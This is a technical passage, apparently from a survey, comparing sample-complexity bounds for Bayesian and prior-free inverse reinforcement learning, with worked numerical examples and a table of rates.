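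| Calculation | Queries |
|---|---|
| Information-gain theorem and Markov's inequality | 11,100 |
| Average posterior probability and Markov's inequality | 50 |
| Birgé's tail bound | 38 |
| Exact, with the number of queries fixed in advance | 19 |
| Exact, stopping as soon as the condition holds | 13 |

Most of the improvement comes from the dependence on $\delta$, which is now logarithmic. Cutting $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises the number in the second row from 50 to 89, but multiplies the number in the first row by 100.

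As in active hypothesis testing, logarithmic growth in $1/\delta$ is probably the best possible. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent sees the rewards, *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, under any adaptive exploration method, the posterior probability that the truly best policy is not optimal cannot keep falling faster than an exponential rate set by the environment. In the two-action problem, the log-odds rise by 0.462 per answer on average, but the upper bound is based on a rise of only 0.120. The bound therefore grows correctly with $1/\delta$ but is too high by a factor of nearly four when $\delta$ is very small.

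An uneven prior makes one guarantee easier and the other harder. If the true reward starts with probability 0.01, the second term of the formula adds 19 queries, for a total of 70. Averaged over the prior, the effect is the reverse. According to *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014), a learner that picks the more probable of two hypotheses errs with probability at most $\sqrt{p_1 p_2}\,\rho^n$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their prior probabilities. To push this below 0.05 takes 20 queries with an even prior but only six with a 99:1 prior. (In fact the second learner needs none, since it is already right 99% of the time.)

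With many candidate rewards, we add up the bounds for the wrong ones. For 1,000 equally likely rewards, this replaces the prior ratio in the numerator with $\ln 999$ and gives 108 queries. The sum only needs to include rewards under which the best policy for $r^*$ has regret above the tolerance, because failing to rule out the others does no harm.

The figure of 108 also assumes that every query separates every wrong reward from the true one. On a grid, two rewards may lead to the same behaviour almost everywhere. If the learner queries states at random and each wrong reward changes the expert's behaviour in ten of 100 states, the average overlap rises to 0.989 and the number of queries to about 1,130. If each wrong reward changes the behaviour in only one state, the learner needs about 11,400 queries. A finite list of rewards therefore makes the number of states irrelevant only if the rewards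 lead to different behaviour in many states, or if the learner knows which states to query.

### Predicting the expert's next action

There is one quantity for which the number of states really does drop out. Before each answer, the learner can predict the expert's action by averaging the candidates' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Call this prediction $\xi_t$. Its total expected error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, satisfies

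$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(P(\cdot|s_t,r^*)\,\|\,\xi_t\right)\right] \le \ln\frac{1}{p(r^*)}$$

for every $n$. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, reviews this result and its consequences, and *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* contains a proof of a few lines. The logarithms in the sum combine into one, the logarithm of the probability that $r^*$ gives the whole sequence of answers divided by the probability that the learner gave it in advance. The learner's probability is a weighted average over all candidates, and one of the terms in that average is $p(r^*)$ times the probability under $r^*$. The ratio is therefore at most $1/p(r^*)$.

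With 1,000 equally likely rewards, the total is at most 6.9 nats, no matter how many queries the learner makes or how it uses past answers to choose them. The expected number of predictions off by more than 0.01 nats is therefore at most 691 on a grid of any size.

The bound holds on average, but an unlucky run is not much worse. Hutter also gives a version for the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions. The chance that its total exceeds $\ln(1/p(r^*))$ by $c$ or more is at most $e^{-c/2}$, so with 1,000 equally likely rewards the total stays below 12.9 in at least 95% of runs. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) derives upper limits on the learner's current error that hold with high probability and shrink quickly. The learner can compute them because they depend only on the data and the prior.

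Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, note that the error of a Bayesian average over the candidates tends to scale with $\ln(1/p(r^*))$, while the error of a learner that uses only its most probable hypothesis tends to scale with $1/p(r^*)$. If the prior probability $p(r^*)$ is 0.001, the first quantity is 6.9 and the second is 1,000. For example, suppose the truth and 999 wrong candidates are equally probable at first, and each wrong candidate differs from the truth at a single step, which is different for each candidate. A learner that uses only its most probable hypothesis and breaks ties badly can follow each wrong candidate at the step where that candidate is wrong, and so make 999 mistakes. The Bayesian average gives little weight to the candidate that is wrong at each step, and its total error is exactly $\ln 1{,}000$.

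Cohen and colleagues use these ideas for an apprentice that has no reward function and only tries to act as the demonstrator would. The environment never resets, and a mistake may be permanent. The apprentice keeps a short list of the most probable models of the demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any model on the list assigns to it, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives 0.6 and 0.4, the apprentice takes the first action with probability 0.6, takes the second with probability 0.1, and asks for help with probability 0.3.

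Cohen and colleagues prove that the apprentice's requests become rare, and that events that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in control stay unlikely with the apprentice in control. Both results require the true demonstrator to be among the models, and the bound on requests grows roughly as the fourth power of $1/w$, where $w$ is the prior weight of the true model. In their simulation, an apprentice with 531,441 models recommends restaurants for a travel agent. Over 20 runs, it made an average of about 487 requests in 32,768 steps, and no client left. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's upper bound on the sum of the cubed request probabilities is about $2 \times 10^{50}$.

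### Why a good prediction is not yet a good plan

For an imitator, predicting the demonstrator is the whole task. A learner that wants low regret needs more than that.

The expert is noisy, and an apprentice that samples actions from the predicted probabilities copies that noise. In the two-action problem with a gap of 1, the apprentice picks the worse action 27% of the time. If the same decision recurs forever with $\gamma = 0.9$, its regret is 2.69 even when its predictions are perfect. Always taking the expert's most likely action would remove this regret, provided the apprentice knows which action that is.

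A learner can predict the expert's choices well without knowing which action is better. Suppose one action is better by 10 but $\beta = 0.01$, so the expert chooses it only 52.5% of the time. A learner that predicts 50% for each action is off by only 0.0012 nats per query, even though it can't tell which action is better. Over a few hundred queries, these errors add up to less than 1 nat.

The prediction bound also covers only states where the learner sees the expert act. In the 3×3 gridworld, the last move of the detour had the same probability whether the top centre square was hazardous or harmless. A learner that saw only this move would predict it perfectly from the start and never find out whether the shortcut was safe. A regret guarantee therefore needs queries, like those assumed in the previous derivation, on which the rewards that matter lead to different predictions.

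### Continuous priors

A continuous prior gives every single reward probability zero, so $\ln(1/p(r^*))$ is infinite. What counts instead is the prior probability of rewards so close to the true one that the data can't yet tell them apart. After $n$ answers a learner can typically locate a parameter to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With $d$ parameters, this neighbourhood has a volume proportional to $n^{-d/2}$, and the logarithm of its inverse contributes $\frac{d}{2}\ln n$. Under some smoothness conditions, Hutter's bound on the total prediction error becomes

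$$\ln\frac{1}{p(\theta^*)} + \frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{n}{2\pi} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\det J,$$

plus a term that vanishes as $n$ grows. Here $p(\theta^*)$ is the prior density at the true parameters, and the matrix $J$ (the average Fisher information) measures how sharply the expert's behaviour depends on them.

For 1,000 answers, the middle term is 7.6 nats with three parameters (0.008 per answer) and 253 nats with 100 parameters (0.25 per answer). With 100 parameters, the bound is almost uninformative, because even a coin-toss prediction in the two-action problem is off by only 0.111 nats per answer. With three, the bound is about as good as for a list of 1,000 rewards.

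A list of rewards can also approximate a continuous prior. Hutter shows in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* that if the list lacks the true distribution but includes a nearby one, the bound rises only by the total divergence between the two. If the nearest of 1,000 rewards mispredicts the expert by 0.001 nats per answer, then after 1,000 answers the bound is 7.9 nats instead of 6.9. This extra error grows with each answer, so a coarse list eventually limits how much the learner can find out.

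Birgé shows that in problems with finitely many parameters, the posterior itself concentrates within a distance of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the true distribution if the prior puts enough probability on small neighbourhoods of the truth. His theorem gives explicit constants rather than only a limiting result, but the constants are large. With his estimate of a model's complexity, $d \ln 9$, the proof requires at least about 1,700 observations for three parameters and 56,000 for 100.

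### Few parameters, many states

Experiments suggest that the problem is easy when the rewards depend on a few shared parameters. Bajgar and colleagues tested their learner on a 6×6 grid with three unknown penalties, for mud, water and lava. It found an optimal policy within ten queries in all 16 runs. Each query returned a whole trajectory, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 50 or so single actions the learner needed on the 10×10 grid, where all 100 rewards were independent.

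Mandyam and colleagues found a similar contrast with their kernel-density method, which learns the likelihood from agents with known rewards. On a 5×5 grid with 25 separate rewards, the posterior mean explained the expert's behaviour but was clearly wrong in some squares. On a 10×10 grid where the reward depended on two weights, one for each coordinate, the method recovered the signs and relative sizes of both. Kernel density estimation probably accounts for part of this difference, because it needs far more training data as the number of reward parameters grows.

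Mandyam and colleagues also prove that their posterior is consistent. As the numbers of expert demonstrations and separate training demonstrations both grow without limit, nearly all the posterior probability ends up on rewards that predict almost the same data as the true reward. The proof assumes that the set of rewards is closed and bounded and that the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true reward, with closeness measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. They describe this as the first such guarantee for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

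The consistency theorem gives no convergence rate, so we can't use it to determine whether 100 demonstrations are enough or a million are needed. It also treats two rewards as equivalent if they produce the same distribution of demonstrations, even though the optimal actions under these rewards may be very different in states that never appear in the data.

Doob's consistency theorem, a much older result, requires almost no conditions on the prior. *Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) restates it: if unlimited data would identify the truth, the posterior converges to the truth, except on a set of truths to which the prior gives probability zero. If the prior rules out the true reward, that reward is in this set, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence.

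### A confident prior on the wrong reward

A learner in the two-action problem can certify the wrong action without seeing any demonstrations, much as the gridworld learner certified the shortcut without requesting one. With $\delta = 0.05$, this happens if action 1 is better but the prior gives probability 0.99 to the reward under which action 2 is better.

None of the results above rules this out. The bound of 70 queries for a true reward with a prior probability of 0.01 holds only for a learner that keeps making queries. Consistency describes what happens with unlimited data, but this learner has no data.

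Requiring a minimum number of queries helps. If the learner must ask ten times before it may stop, the chance that action 2 still meets the condition after the tenth answer is 10%. With a minimum of 20, the chance is 2.3%. Ten answers will also often suggest that the prior is wrong. In 73% of runs, the expert picks action 1 at least seven times, which had a probability of about 1.3% under the prior.

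If the prior rules out the true reward, more demonstrations cannot correct the error. On the grid with mud, water and lava, the prior for each penalty is uniform between −100 and 0. If the expert actually liked mud and its reward were +5, the posterior would concentrate near zero, and more demonstrations would narrow it further around that wrong value.

Milder versions of the problem are harder to notice. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) warn in *KD-BIRL*, the revised version of their paper, that an informative prior can bias the result or make the posterior less sensitive to new demonstrations. This is one reason they put their knowledge of related tasks into the likelihood instead of the prior.

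### Checking a prior before relying on it

The simplest way to check a prior is to draw rewards from it, plan under each one and look at the resulting behaviour. This often shows that a prior chosen to be neutral favours particular behaviour. In the 3×3 gridworld, for example, the detour is optimal whenever the penalty on the top centre square exceeds 1.71. If the prior on that penalty is uniform between 0 and 100, this happens in 98.3% of draws, so a learner with $\delta = 0.05$ would certify the detour without any demonstrations.

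If the logarithm of the penalty is uniform instead, with penalties between 0.01 and 100, the shortcut is optimal in 56% of draws, and the learner has to make a query. Both priors are "uniform", but a distribution that is flat on one scale is not flat on another, which Hutter discusses as a standard objection to such priors. One remedy is Jeffreys' prior, which weights parameters by how strongly they affect the data and does not depend on the choice of scale. In inverse reinforcement learning, though, it would depend on which states the learner plans to query.

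A prior with heavier tails protects against rewards of an unexpected size. Under a normal prior with a standard deviation of 3, as in the random gridworlds, a reward of −30 has a density $e^{50}$ times lower than a reward of 0. Under a Student t distribution with the same scale and three degrees of freedom, the factor is only $e^{7.1}$. If each answer shifted the log-odds by 0.462, as in the two-action problem, overcoming the first factor would take about 108 answers and overcoming the second about 15. However, heavier tails also make large regrets more probable at the outset, so the learner may need more demonstrations before it can stop when the reward is ordinary.

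Someone who is unsure whether the rewards have a simple structure can mix two priors. For example, half the probability could go to rewards with one penalty per terrain type and half to rewards that vary freely from square to square. The mixture guards against assuming a structure that isn't there, and it raises the bounds only slightly. Halving the prior probability of the truth adds at most $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats to the prediction bound, and about three queries to the bound of 50 if the competing reward's prior probability stays the same.

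Finally, the learner can compute the regret quantile under several priors and stop only when one policy meets the PAC condition under all of them. Suppose it uses three priors in the two-action problem, with odds of 99:1, 1:1 and 1:99. Under the least favourable prior, an action must lead by eight answers to meet the condition, compared with three under the even prior. The average number of queries rises from 5.9 to 17.3, but the learner picks the wrong action in only 0.03% of runs, whichever reward is true.

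## What bounds without a prior say about the achievable number

Two decades before the Bayesian bound appeared, researchers were already proving bounds on how many demonstrations inverse reinforcement learning needs. These earlier bounds hold for whichever reward the expert has, so they need no prior. They are hard to compare directly with the nine trillion queries of the Bayesian forecast, because the papers count different things (whole trajectories, single expert actions, or samples of how the environment behaves) and assume different kinds of expert. Some also recover a policy, while others recover a reward or a set of rewards.

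They also use $\delta$ for the chance that, for a fixed true reward, random data mislead the learner. This is a sampling error probability, so the formulas below use $\kappa$ for it.

### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, such as whether a car has just hit another one. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute weights sum to at most 1. Return is linear in the reward, so

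$$V^\pi = w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right],$$

where $w$ holds the weights and $\phi(s)$ the features of state $s$. A policy's return depends only on the $k$ numbers in $\mu(\pi)$, its feature expectations. If the apprentice's feature expectations are within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, its return is within $\epsilon$ of the expert's under every allowed set of weights, including the true one.

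The algorithm finds weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, plans for those weights, and adds the new policy to its list. It stops when the margin falls to the tolerance. At the start of each run, the apprentice picks a policy from the list at random, with probabilities that bring its average feature expectations close to the expert's. The weights the algorithm finds need not resemble the true ones.

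The expert's trajectories serve only to estimate the expert's feature expectations. Each discounted feature total lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays, says that the average over $N$ trajectories is off by more than $\tau$ with probability at most $2e^{-2N\tau^2(1-\gamma)^2}$. Allowing each feature an error of $\epsilon/(2\sqrt{k})$ keeps the total error below $\epsilon/2$, which leaves the other half of the tolerance for the matching. Adding up the $k$ failure probabilities gives Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of expert trajectories:

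$$N \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\kappa}.$$

With eight features, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = \kappa = 0.1$, this is 812,000 trajectories. Stopping each one after 44 steps adds at most another 0.1 of error and makes the total about 36 million expert actions. The number of states does not appear in the bound, because estimating eight averages takes no more trajectories on a grid of a million squares than on a small one. Abbeel and Ng's test grid had 16,384 squares but only 64 features.

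Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, remove the factor of $k$ in front. Since the weights sum to 1, it is enough for each feature expectation to be accurate separately, and their bound is

$$N \ge \frac{2}{(\epsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\kappa}, \qquad \epsilon' \le \frac{\epsilon}{3}.$$

The condition on $\epsilon'$ hides a factor of nine, so this bound is the lower of the two only when there are more than nine features:

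| Features | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 812,000 | 914,000 |
| 64 | 9.2 million | 1.3 million |

Syed and Schapire believe that their analysis also covers Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, in which case the saving comes from the proof.

The second formula grows with the logarithm of $k$. If every state has its own feature, it gives 1.4 million trajectories for 100 states and 3.0 million for a million states. However, the absolute values of the weights must sum to 1. If the reward of each of 100 states can be as large as 1, the learner has to divide all the rewards by 100 to meet this condition, which reduces a tolerance of 0.1 to 0.001 and raises the bound by a factor of 10,000. Estimating all the visit frequencies together avoids most of this increase, but the resulting bound still grows in proportion to the number of states.

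Both theorems compare the apprentice with the expert, not with the best policy. An apprentice that perfectly matches a noisy expert's features therefore has the same regret as the expert, which was 2.69 in the recurring two-action problem. Syed and Schapire's method can outperform the expert when the learner knows the sign of each weight. It treats learning as a game in which the apprentice picks a policy and an adversary picks the weights, and it guarantees the apprentice a return of at least the expert's return plus the game's value, minus $\epsilon$. If the only feature marks the better action and the learner knows that its weight is positive, the game's value is 2.69 and the apprentice acts optimally. This gain comes entirely from knowing the sign, not from the demonstrations.

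Feature matching also ignores the actions that the expert turned down, which is one reason why Brown and Niekum needed far fewer trajectories.

### Paying for unknown dynamics

The next results cover environments with finitely many states and no features. The learner doesn't know the transition function in these settings, and most of the samples are needed to estimate it. The Bayesian bound doesn't include those samples.

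Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the learner the expert's complete optimal policy and ask for one reward under which that policy is optimal. With known transitions this would be a linear programme and would need no samples at all. With estimated transitions, a reward that makes the policy optimal in the learner's model may fail in the real environment. To rule this out, they assume a margin: under some reward whose absolute values sum to 1, the expert's action beats every alternative by at least $b$ in every state. It is then enough to have

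$$N \ge \frac{64}{\alpha b^2}\left(\frac{(|S|-1)\gamma+1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)^2 \ln\frac{4|S||A|}{\kappa}$$

transition samples, where $\alpha$ is the smallest probability of reaching any given state in one step from the start.

The paper's summary of this bound, order $|S|^2\log(|S||A|)$, treats $\alpha$ and $b$ as constants. But the probabilities of reaching $|S|$ different states in one step sum to 1, so $\alpha$ is at most $1/|S|$, and the bound grows at least as fast as $|S|^3$.

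Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no method can succeed with too few samples. They construct $|S|$ problems with nearly identical transitions, each of which needs a different reward, and ask how much data it takes to tell which problem the learner faces. By Fano's inequality, a method that succeeds at least half the time must collect at least $\frac{1}{2}\ln|S| - \ln 2$ nats of information. With 100 states this is 1.61 nats, and each observed step supplies at most 0.035, so the learner needs about 47 steps. In general the number grows as $|S|\log|S|$. (A later paper describes this as a number of trajectories, but the proof counts the steps of a single trajectory.)

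At the same margin $b$, the upper bound is larger than the lower bound by a factor of about $|S|^4$, even before accounting for $\alpha$. The terms $|S|^2\log(|S||A|)$ in the upper bound and $|S|\log|S|$ in the lower bound account for only one factor of $|S|$. The rest arises because the margin in the hard problems shrinks as $|S|^{-3/2}$. In one of Komanduru and Honorio's test problems, with seven states, seven actions, $\gamma = 0.1$ and a margin of 0.0032, the lower bound is about 370 samples. The upper bound is about 1.3 billion for $\kappa = 0.1$, even if the first step reaches all seven states equally often. They ran five methods on this problem, including Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. With sample sizes near the lower bound, all five recovered the right policy in fewer than half the trials, and those that improved did so only well above it.

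### Recovering every compatible reward

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask for the whole set of rewards that make the expert optimal. Episodes last $H$ steps, and every reward in the set has the form

$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \sum_{s'} p_h(s'|s,a)V_{h+1}(s') - A_h(s,a)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{the expert never takes } a \text{ in } s],$$

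where $V$ can be any function, $A$ any function that is never negative, and $p_h$ gives the transition probabilities at step $h$. The learner needs only two facts from outside, namely which actions the expert takes and what the transition probabilities are. If the expert is deterministic, one look at each state at each step settles the first exactly. The transition probabilities are what the learner has to estimate with error.

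Metelli and colleagues prove that, even when the learner knows the expert's policy, some problems require at least on the order of

$$\frac{H^3|S||A|}{\epsilon^2}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\kappa} + |S|\right)$$

samples from a simulator that returns a next state for any state and action. The error $\epsilon$ is the largest mistake in any single reward. Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this rate up to logarithms. If the transitions are the same at every step, one factor of $H$ drops out. For 100 states, five actions, $H = 10$ and $\epsilon = \kappa = 0.1$, that leaves about 500 million samples, ignoring constants. A learner that knows the transitions and watches a deterministic expert needs at most 1,000 expert actions, one per state and step, and recovers the set exactly.

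The $|S|$ inside the brackets appears because the learner must recover every compatible reward. These include a reward for each possible $V$, so the learner must know the full distribution over next states, whereas for one particular $V$ it would need only the average of $V$ over that distribution.

Simulators of this kind are rare, and Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, do without one. From full trajectories of an optimal expert, their algorithm recovers the rewards after about

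$$\frac{H^3|S|\ln M}{\epsilon^2}$$

trajectories, ignoring logarithms, with accuracy measured along the expert's own paths. Here $M$ is the number of value functions needed to approximate all those of interest, and $\ln M$ is at most about $|S|$, again up to logarithms. A learner that explores for itself, and sees at each step what the expert would do, needs about $H^4|S||A|\ln M/\epsilon^2$ episodes but gets accuracy along every policy's paths.

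One of their theorems separates the cost of learning the transitions from the cost of learning the expert's behaviour. It covers data that someone other than the expert may have collected, with a label for what the expert would have done. When the data cover the relevant states well, the bound is roughly

$$\frac{H^4|S|\ln M}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{H^2|S|}{\Delta\,\epsilon},$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest probability with which the expert takes any action it ever takes. Finding out which actions the expert uses accounts for the second term, and the transitions account for the first. For $H = 10$, 100 states, $\ln M = 100$ and $\epsilon = \Delta = 0.1$, the first term is $10^{10}$ and the second is $10^6$.

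Zhao and colleagues also show when an accurate reward gives low regret. Their algorithm deliberately underestimates rewards where the data are thin, so that the estimate $\hat r$ is never above the true reward $r$. Suppose the best policy $\pi^*$ loses at most $\epsilon$ in return when $\hat r$ replaces $r$, and the apprentice $\hat\pi$ is optimal for $\hat r$. Then

$$V^{\hat\pi}_r \ge V^{\hat\pi}_{\hat r} \ge V^{\pi^*}_{\hat r} \ge V^{\pi^*}_r - \epsilon,$$

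so the apprentice's regret is at most $\epsilon$. The first inequality fails if $\hat r$ can be too high, since the apprentice would then chase rewards that are not there.

All of this work assumes that the expert takes only optimal actions. A Boltzmann-rational expert takes every action with positive probability, so the formula for compatible rewards would imply that all actions are equally good.

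### Fast rates when the dynamics are known

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour, gives the sharpest recent analysis and returns to known dynamics and weighted features. It models the expert as soft-optimal, meaning that the expert maximises its return plus $1/\beta$ times the entropy of its choices. A Boltzmann-rational expert is slightly different because its Q-values assume perfect play after the current action, but the two models coincide when there is only one decision.

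For a reward with $d$ weights $\theta$, the min-max loss is

$$\hat L(\theta) = \max_\pi\left\{\theta\cdot\phi(\pi) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\mathcal{H}(\pi)\right\} - \theta\cdot\hat\phi_E,$$

where $\phi(\pi)$ is the expected feature total over an episode, $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy's choices, and $\hat\phi_E$ is the average feature total in the expert's trajectories. The learner picks the weights that minimise this loss, and so the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best policy. The slope of the loss is $\phi(\pi_\theta) - \hat\phi_E$, with $\pi_\theta$ the soft-optimal policy for $\theta$. At a minimum inside the allowed range the slope is zero, so the learned policy has the same features as the demonstrations. This is feature matching again, except that the entropy term singles out one policy among the many that match.

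Suppose the expert fits the model and the dynamics are deterministic. Classical large-sample theory then says that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learned policy's averages about

$$\frac{d}{2N}$$

after $N$ trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the divergence falls at this rate for finite $N$ too, with high probability, once $N$ passes a threshold that depends on the problem. The squared error in the weights falls equally fast if errors in each direction count in proportion to how much they change behaviour. The expert need not visit every state.

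A Bayesian learner with a smooth prior has the same rate. Its total prediction error grows as $\frac{d}{2}\ln N$, so the $N$th demonstration adds about $d/(2N)$.

When the dynamics are random, an effective dimension $d_\star$ replaces the number of weights $d$. It is the trace of $\Sigma_E H_\star^{-1}$, where $\Sigma_E$ is the covariance of the feature totals across the expert's trajectories and $H_\star$ is the curvature of the loss at the best weights. The trace sums, over all directions, the noise in the data relative to the curvature of the loss. In the deterministic case $d_\star$ equals $d/\beta$, and in general the divergence is about $\beta d_\star/(2N)$.

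Randomness in the environment can increase the number of trajectories the learner needs. In the two-action problem with $\beta = 1$ and a single feature that is 1 for the better action and 0 for the other, the expert's choices give the feature a variance of $0.731 \times 0.269 = 0.197$, and $d_\star = 1$. Now suppose a fair coin toss after each choice adds 0 or 1 to the feature total. The toss adds 0.25 to the variance but no information about the reward, so $d_\star$ rises to $1 + 0.25/0.197 = 2.27$ and the learner needs more than twice as many trajectories.

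A learner that fits the likelihood of the expert's actions doesn't need these extra demonstrations, because the coin toss is not one of the expert's actions. But the likelihood is no longer convex when transitions are random, so an optimiser may get stuck, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any efficient algorithm achieves the best rate. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning also scores actions given states, so it should avoid the extra demonstrations too, but need more computation.

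They also prove a lower bound that holds even if the learner knows that the true weights lie in an arbitrarily small region. For every method, some weights in that region lead to a squared error of at least a constant times $d/(\beta N)$ with probability at least one half. With deterministic dynamics, this matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors, so no method can improve on the $1/N$ rate.

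### From divergence to regret

The rate is less fast when measured in returns. If returns span a range of $B$, Pinsker's inequality limits the difference between the expert's return and the apprentice's to $B\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where KL is the divergence between their trajectories. Substituting $d/(2N)$ and solving for a difference of $\epsilon$ gives

$$N \approx \frac{dB^2}{4\epsilon^2}.$$

For eight weights, a range of 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, this is 20,000 trajectories, compared with 812,000 from Abbeel and Ng. Part of the difference comes from assuming a soft-optimal expert with a known $\beta$, and the smaller figure is a large-sample average that does not account for unlucky samples. Both numbers grow as $1/\epsilon^2$. In the two-action problem, going from 100 demonstrations to 10,000 divides the divergence by 100, from 0.005 to 0.00005, but divides the typical difference in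 return by only 10, from 0.035 to 0.0035.

That difference is again relative to the expert. If the learner instead always takes the action the expert chose more often, the probability that this action is wrong after 100 answers is at most $0.887^{100}$, about six in a million.

### States that the demonstrations miss

A passive learner has no say in where it sees the expert act. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli's theorem for a deterministic expert asks for

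$$N \ge \frac{1}{p_{\min}}\ln\frac{|S|}{\kappa}$$

trajectories, where $|S|$ counts only the states the expert can reach and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest probability that one trajectory visits any of them. This is a rounded form of the calculation that gave 59 trajectories for 25 states and $p_{\min} = 0.1$, and it gives 63. The theorem also requires trajectories at least as long as the total number of states. If there are no others, that means 1,575 expert actions to learn 25 facts, and an active learner could ask for them in 25 queries.

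The bound is much larger when the expert rarely reaches some states. If an agent slips to its left 15% of the time, and the expert reaches some square only after three such slips in a row, then $p_{\min} = 0.0034$. With 100 states and $\kappa = 0.05$, the bound is about 2,250 trajectories.

Low regret doesn't require full coverage, though. An apprentice that copies a deterministic, optimal expert in every state it has seen can go wrong only by reaching an unseen state. The probability that a state with visit probability $p$ is missing from all $N$ demonstrated trajectories and then appears in the next run is $p(1-p)^N$, which is at most $1/(eN)$. If a mistake lowers the return by at most $L$, the apprentice's regret, averaged over possible data sets, is at most $L|S|/(eN)$. With 100 states, $L = 10$ and a tolerance of $\epsilon = 0.1$, about 3,700 trajectories are enough, however rare some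 of the states are. This number grows only as $1/\epsilon$ because observations of a deterministic expert are noise-free.

For a Boltzmann-rational expert, Lazzati and Metelli need

$$N \ge \frac{33}{p_{\min}\,\epsilon^2\,\pi_{\min}}\ln^2\frac{8|S||A|}{\kappa}$$

trajectories, where $\pi_{\min}$ is a lower limit on the probability of the expert's rarest action and $\epsilon$ is the error in their reward centroid. With 25 states, four actions, $p_{\min} = \epsilon = 0.1$ and $\pi_{\min} = \kappa = 0.05$, the bound is 62 million, about a million times the figure for a deterministic expert. It also gets worse as the expert improves, since bad actions become rarer and the method has to estimate the logarithms of their probabilities. An apprentice in the same environment only has to avoid those actions, so much of this cost is probably specific to the centroid.

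### Comparing the rates

The last row of the table gives the Bayesian bound for active queries when tolerances are small. The table omits constants, and Zhao and colleagues' row also omits logarithms.

| Result | What it counts | Expert | Dynamics | What the learner gets | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | Expert trajectories | Any | Known | Nearly the expert's return | $\frac{k\ln(k/\kappa)}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}$ |
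| Syed and Schapire | Expert trajectories | Any | Known | Nearly the expert's return, or better | $\frac{\ln(k/\kappa)}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}$ |
| Komanduru and Honorio, upper | Transition samples | Optimal, policy given | Unknown | One compatible reward | $\frac{\lvert S\rvert^2\ln(\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert/\kappa)}{\alpha b^2}$ |
| Komanduru and Honorio, lower | Observed steps | Optimal, policy given | Unknown | One compatible reward | $\lvert S\rvert\ln\lvert S\rvert$ |
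| Metelli and colleagues | Simulator samples | Optimal, policy given | Unknown | All compatible rewards | $\frac{H^3\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert(\ln(1/\kappa)+\lvert S\rvert)}{\epsilon^2}$ |
| Zhao and colleagues | Expert trajectories | Optimal | Unknown | All compatible rewards, along the expert's paths | $\frac{H^3\lvert S\rvert\ln M}{\epsilon^2}$ |
| *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Expert trajectories | Soft-optimal | Known, deterministic | Trajectories within divergence $x$ of the expert's | $\frac{d\ln(1/\kappa)}{x}$ |
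| Lazzati and Metelli | Expert trajectories | Optimal, deterministic | Not needed | The expert's action in every state it can reach | $\frac{\ln(\lvert S\rvert/\kappa)}{p_{\min}}$ |
| Bajgar and colleagues | Expert actions in chosen states | Boltzmann-rational | Known | Regret at most $\epsilon$ with posterior probability $1-\delta$ | $\frac{\lvert A\rvert^7\lvert S\rvert^2}{\delta\beta^2(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}$ |

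Komanduru and Honorio's lower bound of $|S|\ln|S|$ does not limit how far the Bayesian bound of $|S|^2$ can be lowered, because it counts the samples needed to learn the transitions, which the Bayesian learner is given. The 500 million simulator samples also go toward learning transitions. They do not conflict with the 50 queries that were enough on a 100-state grid, because that learner had no transitions to estimate and needed a good policy for only one reward. The feature-matching rows guarantee only the expert's return, so their smaller numbers are not evidence that low regret takes few demonstrations when the expert is noisy.

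The Bayesian bound's factor of $1/\epsilon^2$ is necessary when actions differ by little more than the tolerance. Its $1/\delta$ and its second factor of $|S|$ overstate the number of demonstrations needed, and a lower bound for the Bayesian learner's own problem shows by how much.

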